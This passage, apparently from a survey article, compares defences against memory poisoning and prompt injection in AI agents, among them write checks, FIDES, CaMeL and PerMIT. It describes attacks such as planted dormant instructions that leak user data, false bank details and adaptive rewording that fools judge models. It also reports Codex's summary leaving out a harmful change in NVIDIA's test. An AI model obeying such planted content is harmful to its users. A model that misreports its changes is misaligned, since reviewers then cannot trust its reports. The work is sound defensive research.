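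Pulipaka and colleagues also tested two kinds of detector. A scanner running on the open model Gemma-4-26B scored above 0.96 at locating hostile passages. Simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity separated poisoned documents from clean ones with scores of 0.93 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Developers who use a model through an API usually can't see that activity, so the model's provider would have to run the classifiers. The adaptive attack targeted the instructions, so it didn't test how well either kind of detector would resist an attacker who knew about it.

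### Scoring each entry before storing it

Torres and colleagues built a stricter write check, AM-Sentry, for their simulated office assistants. Its three versions all use a language model as a judge. The first asks only whether an entry might be useful. The second scores the entry's origin *o*, trustworthiness *r*, type *t* and usefulness *u* from 0 to 1, and ordinary code then admits it if

0.6*u* + 0.4*r* > 0.4 and *t*(1 − *o*) < 0.6.

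The second condition is meant to block dangerous entries, but it can't block a false address. The scoring guide gives contact information a type score of 0.1, so *t*(1 − *o*) can't exceed 0.1 even if the source is unknown. If the judge considers the entry essential (*u* = 1), it also passes the first condition with zero trust, since 0.6 is more than 0.4. Torres and colleagues introduce the problem with attacks that include redirecting a colleague's email. The formula may help explain why this version still let through at least 70% of hostile messages on the GPT and Gemini models.

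The third version scores each entry on seven points, including whether it could change the agent's behaviour, and rejects the entry outright if that risk is too high. A second judge then checks for signs that the entry manipulated the first judge. On three of the four models, this cut the share of hostile messages stored from about 98% without a defence to an average of 15%. The fourth model, the small Llama 3.1 8B, still stored 77%.

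Usefulness fell only slightly in the researchers' own test of a simulated working week. With the stricter settings, similarity to the correct answers dropped by 0.01 to 0.04 on most models for one memory system they report in detail. They chose the weights by intuition and tested only attackers who didn't know about the defence.

### Storing only what the user typed

A blunter rule judges content only by where it came from. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested four simple defences on an email assistant. In the attack, a hostile email plants an instruction that does nothing until the user mentions a sensitive subject such as tax or health. The assistant then sends the user's details to the attacker. An automated search rewrote each hostile email for up to 40 rounds to work against the specific memory system and defence being tested.

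Without a defence, the attack succeeded up to 85% of the time on GPT-5-mini and 100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, even after 100 harmless sessions. The four defences reduced the attack's success rate to 0–5% in most configurations, but their effect on the agent's usefulness varied widely with the task.

One of the defences keeps only the user's own prompts in memory. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested it on four other models as a comparison for its own design. With a memory that the agent searches for relevant text, this defence cut attack success from 80% to zero on Kimi K2.5 and from 20% to zero on GPT-5.4. Average usefulness fell by 5 to 12 points across the four models, but some kinds of task suffered far more. A stricter score, which drops to zero if the agent fails completely at any one of seven capabilities, fell from 99 to 66 on GPT-5.4 and from 67 to zero on GLM-5.

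The rule also stopped fewer attacks with the memory system Mem0, where GLM-5 still fell for 10% of attacks, compared with 15% undefended.

Asking the user before saving outside information would keep more of it. But when an email arrives, the user can't know how the assistant will use its contents three months later. Agreeing to remember a supplier's address is a smaller decision than approving a payment to it. Frequent questions also risk confirmation fatigue.

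### Separate stores, and labels that survive a summary

Giving each user a separate memory stops one user's entries from reaching another. It did not protect the victim in Unit 42's travel-assistant demonstration, because the assistant read the hostile page and made the later booking for the same user. Separating memory by task or trust level could help there, for example by keeping what the assistant learns from web pages out of the memory it uses for bookings.

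*AgentKernel* (2026), a design for a system that runs many agents, keeps memories private unless an agent explicitly shares them. It never shares highly sensitive entries automatically. It also labels each memory individually, so one web page doesn't make everything else from a session untrusted.

Labelling items helps only if a run can choose what it reads, because a model's output takes on the label of everything in its context. A high-trust run should therefore be able to limit its reads to trusted entries, and the software around the model has to enforce that limit.

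Yang and colleagues show how hostile content could pass from banking tasks to travel tasks through a shared memory. Giving each type of task its own memory would have prevented this, but the travel assistant would also have lost harmless information, such as the user's budget. Their experiment doesn't measure that loss because they left systematic tests of defences to future work.

A memory entry's label also has to survive summarising, which can remove the entry's hostile wording but keep the part that triggers an action. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a firewall in which the platform maintains metadata on each entry's source, trust level and history of changes. A separate check uses this metadata before the agent takes a risky action.

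An agent's records of its own actions need the same treatment. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, hostile content spread through these records even though the researchers excluded retrieved memories from each new write.

### Comparing memories when a run reads them

Screening memories when an agent retrieves them can catch entries that earlier checks missed, and the screen can take the user's current request into account. Torres and colleagues added a screen that drops retrieved memories if they are irrelevant, contain instructions, contradict trusted information or make unverifiable claims from an untrusted source. With this screen and the strictest write check, attacks succeeded less than 12% of the time on three models and about 20% of the time on Llama.

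The ban on directives treats memories as data, not as instructions. This could stop an entry such as "copy this address into every email" from taking effect, unless it came from a trusted source. But a planted memory can do harm without containing an instruction. If an agent accepts a false bank account as a supplier's, it will use that account when the user asks for a payment.

A-MemGuard, a 2025 defence, compares what an agent would conclude from each of several related memories and treats any outlier as suspicious. For example, if five memories record refunds to the original card, a sixth that would lead the agent to refund a different account is suspect. Torres and colleagues argue that the method doesn't suit factual memories, because a fact such as an email address has no line of reasoning to compare. There may also be only one memory of that fact. An attacker could also plant several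 matching entries so that the false version becomes the majority.

A-MemGuard did little to stop attacks in Jiang and colleagues' tests. With the searchable memory, it changed attack success from 80% to 70% on Kimi, from 20% to 25% on GPT-5.4 and from 10% to 15% on GLM-5. All the rates in these tests are multiples of five, so each increase may come from a single trial. GPT-5.4's average usefulness dropped from 99 to 84. An auditor that used a language model did better, cutting attack success to 0% on Kimi and GPT-5.4 and to 5% on GLM-5.

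### Permissions that shrink after an untrusted read

None of the defences so far can rule out a well-disguised entry. Another option is to let the agent read the entry but restrict what the agent can do afterwards. This applies Biba's low-water mark to tool calls. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* and then built a more flexible version, Microsoft's FIDES.

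FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. One records whether it is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to the calendar:

1. The email tool returns the messages with their labels. FIDES sees that the text is less trusted than the conversation so far, so it stores the text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name.
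2. The main model asks a second, *quarantined* model whether the variable contains a meeting request. The quarantined model has no tools, and the software restricts its answer to yes or no.
3. FIDES labels the answer as untrusted but limited to one bit. The main model can look at it and decide what to do next.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and guests into another variable. The main model passes this variable to the calendar tool without reading it.
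5. Before the tool runs, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. An action with consequences normally requires a trusted decision, though a policy may make an exception for a one-bit answer. Sending data requires that every recipient is allowed to read it.

FIDES's policy check doesn't rely on a model's judgement, so persuasive wording can't get an action past it. Costa and colleagues ran AgentDojo's attacks against a basic agent on GPT-4o and counted 152 successes. FIDES allowed 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on. The basic agent also allowed none once it had label checks.

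The next table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Agent on GPT-4o | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Basic, with label checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Averaged over the four settings, the basic agent completed 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50%. Many tasks failed because the policy worked as intended. Several banking tasks, for example, required the agent to follow instructions in a file, and reading the file removed its right to make payments. With the stronger model o1, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with checks grew to 16 points. Both models are old, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes with the variables.

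FIDES blocks direct flows of data but not what Denning called implicit flows, so someone who can see which tools the agent calls may infer something about the private data that influenced the choice. An outsider can also still corrupt the content of a permitted action. For example, if an email tells the quarantined model to write an empty summary, the agent may send that summary to the right person.

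The guarantee also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but a company labelling its own data doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

### CaMeL fixes the plan first

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, separates the steps of a task from the data those steps handle, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* describes. A privileged model, which sees the user's request but not the content that tools return, writes the whole plan as a short program. As the program runs, a quarantined model without tools extracts values such as dates or addresses from emails or web pages. The software running the program records where each value came from and who may receive it, and passes these records on to anything computed from the value. Before each tool call, the software checks the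 records against a policy and can ask the user to confirm.

A stranger's email therefore can't add a step to the plan, but it can supply a wrong value for an existing step, which the policy has to block. For example, if a user asks the agent to reply to the address given in a document, whoever wrote the document chooses the address.

Fixing the plan in advance also makes some tasks impossible, such as "do whatever is on today's list". Jiang and colleagues report that the versions of CaMeL in another benchmark, AgentDyn, scored zero for usefulness in an automated test on tasks whose steps change along the way. FIDES is more flexible because its main model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one.

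### Keeping the label after the run ends

FIDES doesn't cover memory that lasts across sessions. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that FIDES erases its labels when a run ends. If a low-trust run saves a note and a high-trust run reads it the next day, the second run has no record of where the note came from. FIDES's formal model does label the places that tools write to, so a memory store could in principle keep those labels. CaMeL likewise tracks values within a running program. Jiang and colleagues describe both FIDES and CaMeL as defences for an agent's execution rather than for the whole life of a memory.

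*MemLineage* attaches the label to the memory entry, so entries derived from outside content stay marked in every later session. FIDES could run on top of it and use the saved labels. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents a tracker, NeuroTaint, that saves its record of data origins alongside the memory and restores it later. In one example, an agent stores a financial forecast from a hostile document on day one and uses it in a report on day four. The restored record lets the tracker connect the report to the document. *MemLineage* notes that NeuroTaint doesn't protect its labels cryptographically, which matters if an attacker can alter the store.

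Jiang and colleagues, most of them at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, designed PerMIT for persistent memory. It trusts only what the user types and what a person or model confirms at a gate. A quarantined reader searches the untrusted memory and the main agent receives a reference, which it can pass around but can't use to read the content. When the agent needs to use the content, the gate displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. The person or model therefore decides whether to trust the content when it's about to be used and its purpose is clear, rather than when it's stored.

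The researchers proved two properties and checked the proofs for the single-user version in the proof language Lean. First, every value that reaches a sensitive tool was either typed by the user or confirmed, exactly as it stands, for that tool. Second, changing the hidden memory can't change what the agent does if everything the gate displays and every decision made there stay the same. The proofs hold for sessions of any length, but they assume that the gate's decisions are right. A confirmation also stays valid for later calls to the same tool, so an account number approved for one payment could be used in another with a different amount.

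In tests with the Trojan Hippo attack, 0–10% of attacks succeeded against a gate that accepted everything. Much of the protection therefore came from keeping the text away from the main agent. When the agent's own model decided what the gate accepted, no attack succeeded on any of the four models. Average usefulness was then 83–93%, up to 6 percentage points lower than with the gate that accepted everything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack even without a defence, so its result is not evidence that the gate works.

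These tests also included the strictest defence from *Trojan Hippo Bench*, a policy designed to be provably secure. Das and colleagues found no successful attacks against it, but Jiang and colleagues recorded a 10% attack success rate on GLM-5 with two memory systems. Because a proof of security shouldn't depend on which model is running, the discrepancy suggests that the two groups implemented the policy or counted successes differently.

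PerMIT can also pool confirmations in a memory that many users share. Once enough users have approved an entry for a particular tool, others can use it without rechecking it. Jiang and colleagues let communities of up to 90 agents build such a memory and submitted 12 hostile entries, none of which gained approval. But a single family of models did all the reviewing within each community. In the team's simulations, the risk rose when reviewers tended to make the same mistakes, as models from one family may well do.

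### Watching the sequence of tool calls

A monitor could look for suspicious patterns in an agent's activity log, such as a memory search followed by an email to an outside address. This works only if the log records memory reads. Of the two agents Dash and colleagues tested, OpenClaw would log these reads, but Hermes, which loads its memory automatically, would not.

Ordinary work produces the same pattern, because an assistant that emails a client has good reason to look up the address first. Suppose 1 email in 100 is an attack, and a monitor catches every attack but also flags a quarter of legitimate emails. Out of 10,000 emails, it would flag 100 attacks and 2,475 legitimate emails, so fewer than 4% of the emails it flagged would be attacks. The pattern might help an investigator reconstruct an attack, but it is a poor reason to block an email.

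### Which tests let the attacker adapt

A fixed set of attacks can make a defence look better than it is, as the optimised instructions on Kimi showed. The table compares the main tests on this point.

| Defence | Result under attack | Usefulness | Did the attack adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection detectors (Dash and colleagues) | The best caught 68% of hostile inputs | 1% false alarms | No |
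| Optimised instructions (Pulipaka and colleagues) | 0–6% of false conversational memories stored, or 0–65% after adaptation | Direct requests to remember still worked | Yes |
| Strictest write check and reading screen (Torres and colleagues) | Under 12% success on three models, about 20% on the fourth | Small drop in a simulated week | No |
| Four memory rules (Das and colleagues) | 0–5% success in most configurations | Varied widely by task | Yes |
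| PerMIT with the agent's own model at the gate (Jiang and colleagues) | No successes | 83–93% on average | Not against the model at the gate |
| FIDES with policy checks (Costa and colleagues) | No successes | 50% of tasks, against 84% for an unprotected agent | No |

Adaptive attacks matter most where a model makes the decision, because an attacker can keep rewording the text until the model accepts it. Rewording shouldn't affect FIDES's policy check, which doesn't use the text. An attacker would do better to look for mislabelled data or an action that the policy permits too freely.

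### A research note reduced to two fields

Suppose a company wants 20 new office chairs. A research agent compares suppliers' websites, and a payment agent can spend the company's money. The research agent might leave this note in their shared memory: "Supplier B is the best value at £240 per chair. Delivery takes six weeks, and there is a discount for paying by Friday." The information in the note comes from a web page, and a stranger could have written any part of that page.

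The company can instead put a small program between the two agents, which accepts only a record like this:

| Field | Permitted values | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | A, B or C, all approved in advance | Untrusted, from the web |
| Price per chair | A whole number of pounds from 1 to 500 | Untrusted, from the web |

The payment agent takes the number of chairs from the user's request and the bank details from the company's supplier list. The policy allows the two untrusted fields to influence only this payment. The memory store keeps their labels, so a later run can't treat the price as confirmed by the company.

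There are 3 × 500 = 1,500 possible records, or less than 11 bits of information, and none can contain an instruction or a new bank account. A web page could still mislead the research agent into choosing the worst supplier or reporting £500 for a £240 chair. That false price would add £5,200 to an order of 20 chairs, so the company would also want to limit the order total or check the price against the supplier's signed quotation.

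The payment agent no longer receives information about the slow delivery, the discount or any doubts the research agent had. It also can't pay a better supplier that isn't on the list. Developers could add a field for delivery time, but they have to anticipate which details will matter, and every new field gives an outsider more influence. They can still send the full note to an employee, as long as the payment agent doesn't receive it.

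FIDES supports typed fields of this kind and makes the type part of the label. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need them, so their completion rates don't show how much work agents could do with such answers.

### Disposable workspaces and protected instruction files

A workspace is harder to reduce to a few fields because a coding agent has to read and change whole files. The experiments above tested memory and tool use, so they don't show how well the workspace controls below work. The reasons to use these controls are the paths they close and the results of earlier demonstrations.

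With a disposable workspace, each run starts from a fresh copy of a trusted version of the project, and the system deletes the copy afterwards, keeping only the proposed changes. An instruction file or altered tool from one run can't affect the next unless somebody accepts it as part of those changes. The agent also loses its notes and installed libraries, so it may repeat work. Mounting a shared cache in every copy would make runs faster but would again let one run affect another.

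A fresh copy doesn't protect the run that is using it, because a malicious library can still write an instruction file during the task, as in NVIDIA's test on Codex. Making instruction files read-only addresses part of this problem, but the restriction has to be enforced from outside the agent's own permissions, or a library running with those permissions could undo it. It also has to cover new files, because the library in NVIDIA's test created its instruction file, and locking existing files might not have helped. It is safer to load instructions from the trusted version before any of the project's code runs and ignore instruction files that appear later. The agent then can't update its own instructions, and a person has to approve any useful lesson from one task before it is added.

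Human review is the last check before a change reaches a branch that other runs trust. It works best when the reviewer reads the actual changes, since an agent's summary can leave out a harmful one, as Codex's did in NVIDIA's test. Changes to instruction files deserve a separate approval because one sentence in such a file can affect every later run. Reviewers also have to look again if a change is edited after they approve it. The last step of Khan's second route into Angular, which was untested, depended on maintainers missing such an edit.
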